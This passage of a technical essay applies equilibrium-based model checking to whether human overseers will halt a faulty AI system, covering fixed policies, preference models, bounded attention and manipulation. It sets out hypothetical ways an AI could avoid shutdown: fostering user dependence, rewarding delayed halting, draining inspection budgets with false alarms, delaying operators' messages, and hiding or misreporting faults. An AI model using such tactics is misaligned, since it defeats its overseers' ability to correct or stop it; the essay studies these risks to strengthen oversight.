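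A policy may also leave some choices open. Brice and colleagues write it as a Mealy machine, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for what to do and which memory state to enter next. If there is exactly one rule for each situation, the machine describes a program. If there are several, it can describe a protocol that leaves the agent some room for manoeuvre. The check then has to cover every strategy that the machine allows, and the product game turns this into an ordinary question about equilibria:

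1. Pair each position of the original game with each memory state of the machine.
2. Add a player called Demon, who picks one of the permitted rules at every step. When it is Leader's turn, the rule also fixes Leader's move, so Leader no longer decides anything.
3. Leave the other players' moves and payoffs as they were, and give Demon a payoff of 0 on every run.
4. Ask whether Leader's payoff is above t in every equilibrium of the new game.

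Demon is always indifferent, so none of its choices can stop a profile from being an equilibrium. If any permitted choice leads to a bad outcome when the others respond rationally, some equilibrium of the product game contains that choice. Brice and colleagues prove that the two questions have the same answer for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

If the AI in the fault game may play either p or m, the product game is the fault game with all the AI's payoffs replaced by 0. This game has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In both, the human halts after p and continues after m, but Demon plays p in one and m in the other. The requirement fails in the equilibrium where Demon plays m, so the policy fails the check.

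An open policy doesn't always fail. In an example from the same paper, one player decides when to move from a waiting position to a second position, where Leader can stay or go to a dead end. Both players earn 1 per step for staying in the second position and nothing elsewhere. Leader's machine must stay if the other player waited an odd number of steps, but may stay or go after an even number. The other player can choose to move after an odd number of steps, so both players average 1 in every equilibrium, whatever Demon does.

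The advantage of fixing the policy is clearest when the modeller is wrong about the AI's goal. Suppose the modeller believes the AI in the fault game wants to be halted, and gives it a payoff of 1 for a halt and 0 for continuing. By backward induction, the human still halts after p and continues after m, so the modelled AI plays p. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore satisfies the requirement and the check passes, but the real AI plays m. The product game doesn't use the AI's payoff, so this mistake can't affect its result.

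When the policy is completely open, we can compare the check directly with the ability formula. Let φ be the halting requirement, and let R(σ_AI) be the set of the human's best responses to the AI's strategy σ_AI.

- Ability: there is a σ_H such that, for every σ_AI, ρ(σ_AI, σ_H) ⊨ φ.
- Open fixed-policy check: for every σ_AI and every σ_H in R(σ_AI), ρ(σ_AI, σ_H) ⊨ φ.

The ability formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩φ and the fixed-policy check both cover everything the AI could do. The ability formula needs only one suitable human strategy, while the fixed-policy check needs every strategy the human might sensibly adopt to work. In a turn-based game between one human and one AI, passing the fixed-policy check also implies ability, assuming the human always has a best response. If the human had no strategy that secured φ, the AI would have one that secured ¬φ, and every human response to it would fail, including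 the best ones.

The open check is hard to pass because it fails if even one permitted action would make the human prefer to continue. If the AI can send users any text, some messages could probably persuade them not to halt it. A useful check therefore needs a narrower policy, with limits the developer can enforce, such as blocked access to a tool. If the AI can act outside the written policy, the result doesn't apply to it. The check also assumes that people respond to the AI's actual policy as though they knew it. This assumption makes no difference in the fault game, where the human sees the AI's move before deciding, but it matters when an AI can hide what it is doing.

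### When no equilibrium exists

As in the coin-matching game, a claim about all equilibria is automatically true if there are none. A system can therefore pass a universal check because its players have no rational way to behave.

The same thing can happen with halting. Suppose an AI and a human each choose once, at the same time. The AI either behaves or creates a fault by sabotaging its task. The human either trusts the AI or inspects its work and halts the system if they find sabotage. The human's payoff is again listed first.

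| | Human inspects | Human trusts |
|---|---|---|
| AI behaves | (−1, 0). No fault | (0, 0). No fault |
| AI sabotages | (−1, −1). Fault, system halts | (−10, 1). Fault, system keeps running |

If the AI behaves, the human does better to trust it and save the effort of inspecting. If the human trusts it, the AI does better to sabotage. Sabotage makes inspection worthwhile for the human, and inspection gives the AI a reason to behave. One player can always gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. The answer to A-Nash for the halting requirement is therefore yes, but only because there are no equilibria to check. Running Non-Emptiness as well would reveal this.

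The game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. The AI sabotages with probability 0.1, which makes the human's expected payoff −1 whether or not the human inspects. The human inspects with probability 0.5, which makes the AI's expected payoff 0 whether or not it sabotages. The chance of a fault that nobody halts is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, a risk that the earlier check missed because it had no equilibria to examine and so returned yes by default.

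The fault game can't produce an empty yes of this kind, because its players take turns. As *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) notes, Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan proved that turn-based games with mean-payoff goals always have a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies with finite memory. The same paper describes a turn-based game in which a randomised equilibrium gives one player a payoff of 1, but no deterministic equilibrium gives that player more than 0. So a randomised equilibrium may be unsafe even when deterministic equilibria exist and all of them are safe.

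Taking turns doesn't guarantee an equilibrium if a player's preferences are circular. Bruyère and colleagues give the example of a single player who chooses between a and b and prefers each to the other. Whichever the player chooses, they would prefer the other, so there is no equilibrium. A model of a person with inconsistent preferences could therefore pass every universal check.

A game can have no subgame-perfect equilibrium even when all players have consistent preferences and take turns. Brice's example can be read as one in which two operators, Alice and Bob, work alternate shifts on a faulty system. On each shift, the operator either halts the system or leaves it to the other. Alice goes first.

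| Outcome | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice halts the system | 1 | 1 |
| Bob halts the system | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever halts it | 0 | 3 |

Suppose there were a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Whatever has happened so far, someone must eventually halt the system, because otherwise Alice would do better to halt it herself and get 1. Whenever it is Bob's shift, Bob must be the one who eventually halts it, because if Alice were going to halt it on a later shift, he would do better to halt it first and get 2. Knowing this, Alice always waits. But then Bob can get 3 by never halting the system, so no such equilibrium exists.

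Brice calls this weakness the "temptation of chaos". When a game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, the claim that the system eventually halts and the claim that it runs forever both pass the check. Brice proposes replacing perfect rationality with the closest achievable approximation. A strategy profile is an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In turn-based mean-payoff games there is always a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, and the revised check requires the property to hold in every ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium for that ε.

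In the story of Alice and Bob, the smallest ε is 1. In one qualifying profile, each operator halts the system on their first shift, and Alice could gain 1 by waiting for Bob. In another, both always leave it running, and Alice could gain 1 by halting it. Because nobody halts the system in the second profile, the halting requirement can fail under the repaired check. This result is cautious, because a tolerance of 1 equals Alice's entire loss from never acting. The game also has ordinary Nash equilibria, and the system halts in all of them, but some depend on threats. For example, Bob may halt the system on his shift only because Alice would otherwise halt it on hers, although by then she would do better to wait for him.

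Brice shows that, among the kinds of game studied in the thesis, the repair changes the answer only for subgame-perfect equilibria with mean-payoff goals, as long as the AI's policy has finite memory. With unlimited memory, the problem can also arise in other cases. In one of Brice's examples, a policy makes it worthwhile for the other player to act eventually, but as late as possible. An AI could do the same by offering people a little more for each day they put off halting it, and nothing if they put it off forever. There would be no best day to halt, so no response would count as rational and the AI would pass the check. This matters most when a developer searches automatically for a policy that passes, because the search could find one like this.

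### Two people at one switch

Nash equilibrium considers only changes by one player at a time, which is a problem when halting takes more than one person. Suppose there is a fault and the system halts only if two operators press their buttons in the same round. Both want it to halt and care about nothing else. The ability formula ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩F halted is true. But the profile in which neither operator ever presses is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can halt the system by pressing alone. The answer to E-Nash is yes, and the answer to A-Nash is no.

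Subgame perfection doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If both operators plan never to press, whatever happens, then pressing alone is useless after every history. Neither operator is making a threat, and each would press if the other did.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* analyses a game of this kind and removes its bad equilibria by allowing groups to change strategy together. A group C has a beneficial deviation from a profile if two conditions hold:

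1. No member of C achieves their goal under the profile.
2. C has a joint strategy under which all its members achieve their goals, whatever everyone else does.

The core is the set of profiles from which no group has a beneficial deviation. If neither operator ever presses, both fail to achieve their goal, and pressing together would achieve it for both, so that profile is not in the core. The system halts in every profile in the core, so the answer to A-Core, the version of A-Nash for the core, is yes.

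This yes answer can't be vacuously true, because the core always contains at least one profile when the players' goals are temporal formulas. We can find one by starting with any profile and letting groups with beneficial deviations switch to them, one group at a time. Once a group switches, it succeeds whatever the others do, so it never needs to switch again. There are finitely many players, so the switching must stop, and it can only stop at a profile in the core.

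The second condition in the definition is an ability formula about the group's own goals. The paper proves that if a group can guarantee all its members' goals, then at least one member achieves their goal in every core profile. If every member's goal is the halting requirement, that requirement is therefore met in every core profile. In that case the ability formula settles what happens, provided that the members can act together.

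The result is weaker when the members want different things. One of the paper's examples can be read as an office where a supervisor controls the only switch. The supervisor is satisfied either way, one colleague wants the system to run, and another wants it halted. The supervisor and the second colleague can halt the system together, which would satisfy them both. But the profile in which the system keeps running is also in the core, because the supervisor gains nothing by helping to halt it. In this case, an AI system could avoid being halted just by keeping the supervisor satisfied.

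The core doesn't solve the problem in the fault game either. The profile in which the AI plays m and the human continues is still in the core, because the human can't guarantee more than −2 alone, and the AI already has its highest possible payoff, so it has no reason to join a group.

The core also assumes that the players have a way to make binding agreements, which the paper does not model. Two operators in the same control room may have one, but operators on different continents who communicate only through the AI system may not. If the AI delayed their messages, the ability formula would remain true, but the operators would find it harder to agree. Unless they can coordinate reliably without the AI system, A-Nash is the safer test, and its bad equilibrium is a real risk.

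## Modelling what the human wants

The bad outcome in the fault game occurs because, after m, the human values halting at −4 and continuing at −2, and so continues. For a real system, a modeller would have to obtain such numbers or describe the human's preferences without them.

Suppose the modeller leaves out dependence and counts only the harm from the fault. Halting is then worth 0 and continuing −10, whichever move the AI made. In every Nash equilibrium the human would halt after either move, as in the earlier version where halting after m reduced the payoff by only 1, so the system passes A-Nash. With the original payoffs, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium violates the halting requirement, even though the AI, its options and the formula are the same in both models.

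Another modeller might give the human a dichotomous goal, "neither harmed nor made dependent", written G ¬(harmed ∨ dependent). After p, the human can still achieve this goal by halting. After m, the human is already dependent, so the goal is false whatever happens next, and halting and continuing both count as rational. This game has three subgame-perfect equilibria. In two, the human would halt after either move, so the AI gains nothing from m and may play p or m. In the third, the human continues after m and the AI plays m. The requirement therefore holds in the first two equilibria and fails in the third.

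A dichotomous goal of this kind describes a person who gives up as soon as one thing goes wrong. Most people who have lost something still care about losing more, and richer formats can express that.

### Several goals at once

We can split the human's goal into two. "Unharmed" means the fault does the human no harm, and "served" means the human keeps the services they rely on. Continuing satisfies only "served" after either p or m. Halting satisfies both goals after p, but only "unharmed" after m.

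*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) describes two ways to turn such a list into a single preference. A lexicographic order compares runs on the first goal and considers the next only if they tie. A counting order ranks runs by how many goals they satisfy. Both favour halting after p, but they can differ on m.

| Human's preferences | Choice after m | Requirement in Nash equilibria | Requirement in subgame-perfect equilibria |
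|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | Continue | Holds in some | Fails in all |
| Harm only | Halt | Holds in all | Holds in all |
| One dichotomous goal | Either | Holds in some | Holds in some |
| "Unharmed" first, then "served" | Halt | Holds in all | Holds in all |
| "Served" first, then "unharmed" | Continue | Holds in some | Fails in all |
| Number of goals satisfied | Either | Holds in some | Holds in some |

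A modeller can also give each goal a weight and add up the weights of the goals a run satisfies. The human then halts after m if "unharmed" has the greater weight. An ordered list is an extreme version of this, because a human who puts "unharmed" first would give up any service to avoid the slightest harm. Adopting that order, which a safety team might find natural, more or less assumes the result the check was supposed to establish.

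Under a mean-payoff goal, a player receives a reward at every step and compares runs by their long-run average reward. If each final state of the fault game gives its payoff from the original table as the reward at every step, the averages equal those payoffs. But anything that happens only finitely often in an infinite run doesn't affect the average. Suppose the human can put off halting and loses 10 at every step until then. Halting at the first step and halting at the millionth both give an average of 0, so this human is indifferent to the delay. The effort of pressing the button once doesn't affect the average either.

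Discounting again gives the human a reason to halt the system sooner. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the total penalty is 0 for halting at once, 10 for waiting one step, 15 for waiting two steps, and 20 for never halting.

### Preferences as automata

Each of these formats has its own algorithms, which rarely carry over to another format. Bruyère and Raskin replace them with a single device, an automaton that reads two runs side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. For a human who wants the system to halt as soon as possible, three states are enough:

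1. The automaton waits as long as neither run has reached a halted state.
2. If the second run halts first, the automaton moves to an accepting state and stays there.
3. If the first run halts first, or both halt at the same step, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and stays there.

If neither run ever halts, the automaton waits forever, which also counts as rejecting. The format covers dichotomous goals, ordered lists, counting orders and the halving discount above, but not mean-payoff goals in general.

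Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* that preferences needn't be consistent either. For instance, a player may prefer target B to target C only after visiting target A. An automaton for the fault game could likewise encode a preference for halting unless the AI has already played m, which is one way to describe preferences that the AI itself has changed. Preferences can also be circular. An operator who compares three shutdown procedures by cost, performance and reliability may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

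If preferences are circular, the game may again have no equilibrium, and the check would then pass by default. The 2025 paper shows that testing whether an automaton's preferences are reflexive and transitive is computationally easy. It also shows that if all players' preferences pass that test and their automata can process the two runs independently, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium. A modeller can therefore rule out some default passes before looking for equilibria.

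The automaton is also separate from the model of the system, much as a temporal formula is, so the modeller can try a different account of the human by replacing the automaton without changing the rest of the game.

### Preferences with gaps

Sometimes neither the modeller nor the person being modelled knows which of two outcomes the person would prefer. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, argue that this is common, because comparing all combinations of goals takes too much work. Ten goals give 1,024 combinations and more than half a million pairs to compare. Goals are also not always mutually exclusive. Someone may prefer a clean living room to a clean bedroom, but a robot can clean both if its battery lasts.

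Suppose we leave the two outcomes after m unranked. A player gains by changing strategy only if the new outcome is definitely better, so the human never gains by switching between unranked outcomes. The fault game then has four Nash equilibria:

- The AI plays p or m, and the human would halt after either move (two equilibria). The system halts.
- The AI plays m, and the human continues after m but would halt after p. The system keeps running.
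- The AI plays m, and the human would continue after either move. The system keeps running.

We get the same four equilibria by ranking halting above, below and level with continuing, and pooling the equilibria of the three games. The system therefore passes A-Nash in the fault game only if it would pass under all three rankings, so leaving a doubtful pair unranked is a cautious choice there. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, describe an earlier theorem about pooling equilibria in this way for games in which everyone chooses once, though it requires strong conditions. They also prove that their own games, in which two players take turns and have incomplete preferences over finite runs, always have a Nash equilibrium.

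In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) achieve similar caution by using a list of goals with no order or weights. They fix the system's policy and treat everything else as a single player with these goals. A run is rational if no other run compatible with the policy satisfies all the same goals and at least one more. The system passes if every rational run meets the requirement.

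If the AI's policy is p, halting satisfies both goals and continuing satisfies only one, so halting is the only rational run and the policy passes. If the policy is m, each choice satisfies a goal that the other does not, so both runs are rational and the policy fails. A human who gives the goals positive weights and adds them up, or who ranks the goals in order of priority, always picks a Pareto-optimal run. A pass therefore covers all of these humans, and the modeller doesn't have to know which kind the real human is. However, a system can fail because of trade-offs that hardly anyone would make.

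The method suits one person with several aims better than several people. In Bruyère and colleagues' example, a self-driving car meets two other cars and a set of traffic lights, which together form a single player. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) explains that this treats the parts of the environment as able to collaborate and agree on trade-offs, whereas Nash equilibrium treats each as an independent, selfish player. For the two operators who must press their buttons together, the Pareto check would pass because pressing together achieves their shared goal, but it would miss the equilibrium in which neither presses.

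### People who choose imperfectly

So far the human has always picked the better option when one was available. In logit choice, better options are only more likely. The probability of halting is

P(halt) = e^{λu(halt)} / (e^{λu(halt)} + e^{λu(continue)}),

where u is the human's payoff and λ measures how reliably the human follows it. If λ is 0, the human tosses a coin. As λ grows, the human almost always takes the better option. The odds of halting against continuing are e^{λd}, where d is the payoff for halting minus the payoff for continuing.

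With the original payoffs, d is −2 after m. If λ is 1, the odds of halting are e⁻², or about 0.135, and the human halts with probability 0.12. With the harm-only payoffs, d is 10. If λ is 0.2, the odds are e², or about 7.4. The harm-only system passed A-Nash, but a somewhat careless human who wants to halt it still leaves it running after about 12% of faults.

Under logit choice every action has some chance of happening, so no system with a single moment of decision can meet the halting requirement with certainty. The requirement must instead specify a probability, such as a 99% chance that the system halts after a fault, and it may also need a deadline. Suppose the human with the original payoffs faced the same choice every round, with a 12% chance of halting each time. The system would eventually halt with probability one, so F halted would hold even though the human prefers to continue.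 But the chance of a halt within five rounds would be only 47%.

This calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which may overestimate how reliable human overseers are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks couldn't reveal them. Repeating such checks would not help much.

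Logit choice also requires the modeller to specify how large the differences between payoffs are, and doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. For deterministic equilibria of the fault game, only the order of the payoffs matters, so the human behaves the same way whether halting after m is worth −4 or −400.

### Attitudes to risk

A good deal of evidence suggests that people don't play Nash strategies. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) review it in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* and single out two departures, which are that people make mistakes and avoid risk. Their model combines noisy choice, of which logit is the best-known form, with an aversion to randomness in what other players do. With suitable settings, it reproduces people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. Mazumdar and colleagues chose those settings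 to match the results, so the fit shows that the model can describe how people played, which is an easier test than predicting play in a new game.

Attitudes to risk make no difference in the fault game, because the human knows what each choice will bring. They do matter for the human with a warning light, who continued on green because a 95% chance of gaining 1 outweighed a 5% chance of losing 10. If this human feels losses twice as strongly as gains, continuing is worth 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × 1 = −0.05, so the human halts on green as well as amber. The halting requirement now holds, but the human also stops nineteen healthy systems for every faulty one that the green light missed.

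Attitudes to risk can also make a human less likely to halt the system. Prospect theory, which *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2025) applies to games, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain, but often accept or even seek it when they stand to lose. Suppose halting after m brings a certain loss of 4, while continuing brings a loss of either 9 or nothing, with equal probability. Continuing loses 4.5 on average, so a human who maximises expected payoff halts. But if the felt loss is the square root of the actual one, halting feels like a loss of 2 and continuing like an average loss of 1.5, so the human lets the faulty system continue.

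Krishnan K.S. and colleagues studied a family of games in which players try to meet a shared target, and applied them to an electricity market. When the players became risk-averse, equilibria that treated them unequally disappeared and symmetric ones survived. In one case, a single equilibrium replaced an infinite set. A different attitude to risk can therefore turn a failure under A-Nash into a pass by removing the bad equilibria. However, the results assume that players never seek risk, so they don't cover the gambler in the previous paragraph.

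### Payoffs that depend on expectations

An operator's reasons for halting or not halting a system can be partly social. For example, an operator may feel guilty about leaving a faulty system running if everyone expected a halt, but not if nobody did. A psychological game can model this guilt because its payoffs can depend on what the players expected to happen, whereas ordinary payoffs depend only on what happens.

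Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, added psychological games to PRISM-games, a model checker for games that involve chance. In a psychological equilibrium, everyone's expectations are correct, and no player gains by changing strategy while those expectations stay fixed. The method for a game with one round has four steps:

1. Choose, for each player, the set of actions that the player takes with positive probability.
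2. Write every payoff as a function of the action probabilities. This works because expectations match those probabilities in equilibrium.
3. Require each player's chosen actions to give equal expected payoffs, and all other actions to give no more.
4. Use an optimiser to find the solution with the highest total payoff, then repeat for every other choice of sets and keep the best result.

Two players with two actions each have nine combinations of action sets, and the number grows exponentially with the number of actions. For games with several rounds, the method works backwards from the last round. This fails if a payoff depends on beliefs about an earlier move, so the method allows expectations only about actions in the current state.

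Guilt can change the fault game in this way. Let h be the probability others assign to the human halting after m, and suppose that continuing is worth −2 − 4h to the human, while halting is still worth −4. The human then halts if everyone expects it, because continuing would be worth −6, and continues if nobody does, because continuing is worth −2. Both expectations come true, so the same payoffs can describe a workplace where people stop faulty systems and one where they don't. PRISM-games would select the equilibrium in which the human continues, because the two players' payoffs there add up to −1 rather than −4. With other payoffs it might select the equilibrium in which the human halts and miss the bad one, which is the usual risk of checking only the best equilibrium.

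Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on traffic. In the simplest case, a car with right of way can slow down or keep its speed, and a pedestrian can cross illegally or wait. The pedestrian's fear of being caught lowers their payoff by μ times the probability of crossing. There is always an equilibrium in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. When μ is 2, there is also one in which the car slows down with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2, so the pedestrian could step in front of a car that hasn't slowed down. When μ is 5, only the safe equilibrium remains. Their equations show that the unsafe one disappears above μ = 4, because the car in it slows down with probability 1/2 + μ/8, which can't exceed 1.

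A second study models a cyclist meeting a car that may be autonomous. In an earlier model by Michieli and Badia, once more than 14/17 of cars (about 82%) are autonomous, the only equilibrium has the cyclist riding on and the car stopping. When the cyclist's payoffs also depend on what kind of car they expect, new equilibria appear when the proportion is exactly 14/17. In these, the cyclist gives way, and the car either drives on or stops about 97% of the time. The result is fragile because the equilibria require an extra, indifferent player to choose exactly that proportion.

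In a version of the pedestrian game with several rounds, the players partly remembered each other's past behaviour. The more attention they paid to it, the less often the pedestrian crossed, averaged over randomly sampled equilibria. A ten-round game had 506 states and took about a minute to solve. These studies show how a verdict could depend on fear and memory, and how a modeller could test a range of strengths for each, but none of them measured what real pedestrians fear or remember.

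Resentment might do more for human control than guilt. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also analysed an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a fair or a greedy split and the other accepts or rejects it. Greedy offers can succeed when both players care only about money. If both care enough about returning kindness and unkindness, the fair offer becomes the equilibrium, because a greedy one invites rejection. In the fault game, if the human values punishing an AI that has made them dependent at more than 2, they will halt it after m. The threat to halt then becomes credible, and the AI no longer gains from m.

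### Limited effort

Halting a system also takes effort, which can be represented by restricting the human to simple strategies. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2017), in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, give the example of a ticket machine, which is no use if the only way to buy a ticket is too complicated for most customers. They write a strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and measure its size by the number of symbols in the conditions. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^{≤k}φ means that C has a strategy of size at most k that secures φ.

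This would expose a shutdown procedure that nobody could follow in an emergency. It doesn't help with m, though, because the strategy "if there is a fault, halt; otherwise wait" has size 2. The human has that strategy after m but doesn't want to use it.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) makes every action draw on a budget that never refills. Suppose an operator has the budget for five inspections per shift and must inspect a system before halting it. An AI that raised five false alarms could use up the budget, and the ability formula would then fail. Plain ATL misses this form of interference. But a budget does nothing to discourage the first five inspections and makes the sixth impossible, whereas people seem to weigh the effort each time.

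*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with people about how they oversee AI agents. Participants matched how much they checked to how worthwhile they thought checking was, and they thought it less worthwhile after repeated success. One participant began checking more carefully again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

We can model this by including the attention that checking takes in the human's payoffs. Suppose the harm-only payoffs still apply, but the human learns of a fault only by checking, a check lowers the human's payoff by 1, and a missed fault lowers it by 10. If the chance of a fault is 5%, a check prevents an average loss of 0.5 but lowers the payoff by 1, so the human doesn't check. The human would check only if the chance of a fault were above 10%. The system that passed A-Nash now fails, without any manipulation by the AI.

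The effect of repeated success fits the same model. Suppose the human uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of a fault after n clean checks as 1/(n + 2). They stop checking after eight clean checks, when the estimate falls to 1 in 10 and the expected benefit of another check no longer outweighs the effort. They would then miss a fault in the ninth round.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. When the AI began in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 increased the average number of incidents from 5.05 to 6.20. The simulated human was in control for less of the time but worked harder while in control.

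Evidence from real overseers supports treating attention as a burden on the human, but does not measure how large that burden is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. Their position paper has no measurements of its own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

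In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action spent about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per action, and approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the task. For another 44 people, an AI reviewer let eight harmless actions through. They answered the remaining ten prompts in about 120 seconds and approved 46.1% of the excessive requests.

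Participants therefore didn't scrutinise requests more closely when they saw fewer prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The content of the request mattered more. Among those who reviewed every action by hand, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. These figures shouldn't be used unadjusted in a model of the fault game, because the participants had nothing real at stake and approving an action is not the same as halting a faulty system.

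A modeller also should not infer preferences from approval logs alone. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts when they were short of time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than what people want. Approvals are harder still to interpret when users' experience varies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

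This is a reason to separate the cost of monitoring from the cost of intervening. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, in which people gather evidence until it justifies acting, and intervention. In a game, the human should incur the monitoring cost at every step and the intervention cost only when they act. Under a mean-payoff goal, only the monitoring cost would affect the average.

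### Testing the verdict

Equilibrium is usually defended as a benchmark that shows where the incentives lead before we allow for people making mistakes, misjudging risks and getting tired. The assumption that people play an equilibrium is also fairly weak in the fault game, because the human sees the AI's move and only has to pick the better of two options, without working out anyone else's strategy. The assumption is much stronger when people must guess what a hidden AI is doing, or what a colleague at another switch will do.

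The benchmark is more trustworthy when a system fails than when it passes. With the original payoffs, the human prefers to continue after m, and under logit choice, which allows for random error, the probability of halting stays below one half for every λ above 0. By contrast, the harm-only system passes A-Nash, but a careless human still leaves it running 12% of the time.

A modeller can therefore report both the verdict and the point at which it changes. In the fault game, the verdict depends on d, the payoff for halting after m minus the payoff for continuing. The system passes A-Nash if d is positive and fails if it is zero or negative. Suppose continuing is worth −2 and the modeller knows only that halting is worth between −5 and −1. Then d lies between −3 and 1, and the check is inconclusive. For a safety claim, an inconclusive check should count as a failure until somebody measures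 how much people depend on the system.

Testing the two ends of the range is enough here because the verdict changes at only one value of d. In larger games, changing one payoff can add some equilibria and remove others, so the verdict may change more than once. The modeller then has to test many values, or cover a whole set of preferences at once by using unranked outcomes or the Pareto check. Each new preference model also needs its own Non-Emptiness test.

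Because humans make errors, halting must be better than continuing by some margin for the human to halt reliably. For the human to halt with probability at least 99%, the odds of halting must be at least 99 to 1, so the margin d must be at least ln(99)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. This is about 4.6 if λ is 1 and 23 if λ is 0.2. Under the harm-only payoffs, d is 10, so the first human meets the 99% standard and the second does not, although both want the system halted.

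## Representing manipulation of beliefs and of preferences

So far the modeller has fixed the human's preferences and beliefs before the game begins. An AI that can change them during the game can steer the human's choice without touching the switch. It can work on any of three things:

- incentives, meaning what halting or continuing will actually bring
- beliefs, such as whether there is a fault or how the AI behaves
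- preferences, meaning how much the human values each result

Changes to incentives are the easiest to detect. In the fault game, m lowers the human's payoff for halting to −4, and the failure appears in equilibrium as long as the modeller included that payoff. Changes to beliefs and preferences are harder to detect because the definition of equilibrium makes assumptions about both.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for AI agents that influence one another. Coercion changes incentives by threatening and imposing penalties, deception creates false beliefs, and persuasion changes beliefs or preferences through arguments and framing, without lies or threats. In the paper's main tests, one language model asked another to approve a request that the second had good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Telling the first model to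 use deception raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Some of these increases may come from extra chances to approve, since a rejection ended the baseline runs but not the others. The approver was also an AI model, so the figures don't show how people would respond. If people respond similarly, though, deception is the most effective of the three tactics, and equilibrium checks handle it badly.

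### A reporting game

A second invented example, the reporting game, shows what an equilibrium check can and can't detect about beliefs. A system has a fault with probability q. The AI sees whether there is a fault and reports either "sound" or "faulty". The human sees only the report, then halts the system or lets it run. The AI gets 1 if the system runs and 0 if it halts, whether or not the system is faulty. The human gets 5 if a sound system runs, −10 if a faulty one runs, and 0 for halting.

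In equilibrium, the reports don't help the human. If the human were more likely to continue after "sound" than after "faulty", the AI would report "sound" every time, and the report would carry no information. The same argument applies with the two reports swapped. The human therefore decides as if there were no report. Continuing is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q on average, so the human continues if q is below 1/3 and halts if it is above.

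| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of continuing | 2 | −1 |
| What a rational human does | Always continues | Always halts |
| Chance of a fault that nobody halts | 20% | 0% |
| Human's average payoff | 2 | 0 |
| Human's average payoff if reports were honest | 4 | 3 |

At q = 0.2 the human makes no mistake but never halts a faulty system. An ability formula would not reveal this, but the equilibrium check does, and the table shows how much worse off the human is because the AI stays silent. At q = 0.4 the halting requirement holds, but only because the human also halts the 60% of systems that are sound.

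Carey and Everitt write that an AI can't avoid shutdown by withholding information if it is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. The reporting game suggests an exception. At q = 0.2, an AI that always reports "sound" meets all their conditions, because continuing is the better choice given what the human knows. Yet the AI avoids shutdown by hiding the faults, in exactly the cases where the human would have wanted to shut it down.

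### When the human is wrong about the AI's policy

The system passes at q = 0.4 because the rational human knows that the AI would say "sound" whether or not there is a fault. A human who trusts the report always continues, so the system runs with a fault 40% of the time. This human's average payoff is −1, and they would do better by always halting, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium and A-Nash does not cover it.

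In an equilibrium, each player must respond as well as possible to what the others really do, which rules out a human who wrongly trusts the AI. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires full mutual knowledge of the world and of other players' behaviour. The psychological equilibria of Kwiatkowska and colleagues and the fixed-policy check also assume that the human is right about the AI's policy. All these checks can represent an AI that withholds information, but not one that successfully deceives people about how it behaves.

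The deception doesn't need complete trust to work. Suppose the human thinks the AI reports honestly with probability h and otherwise always says "sound". By Bayes' rule, the human's estimate of the chance of a fault after a "sound" report is

q(1 − h) / (q(1 − h) + 1 − q).

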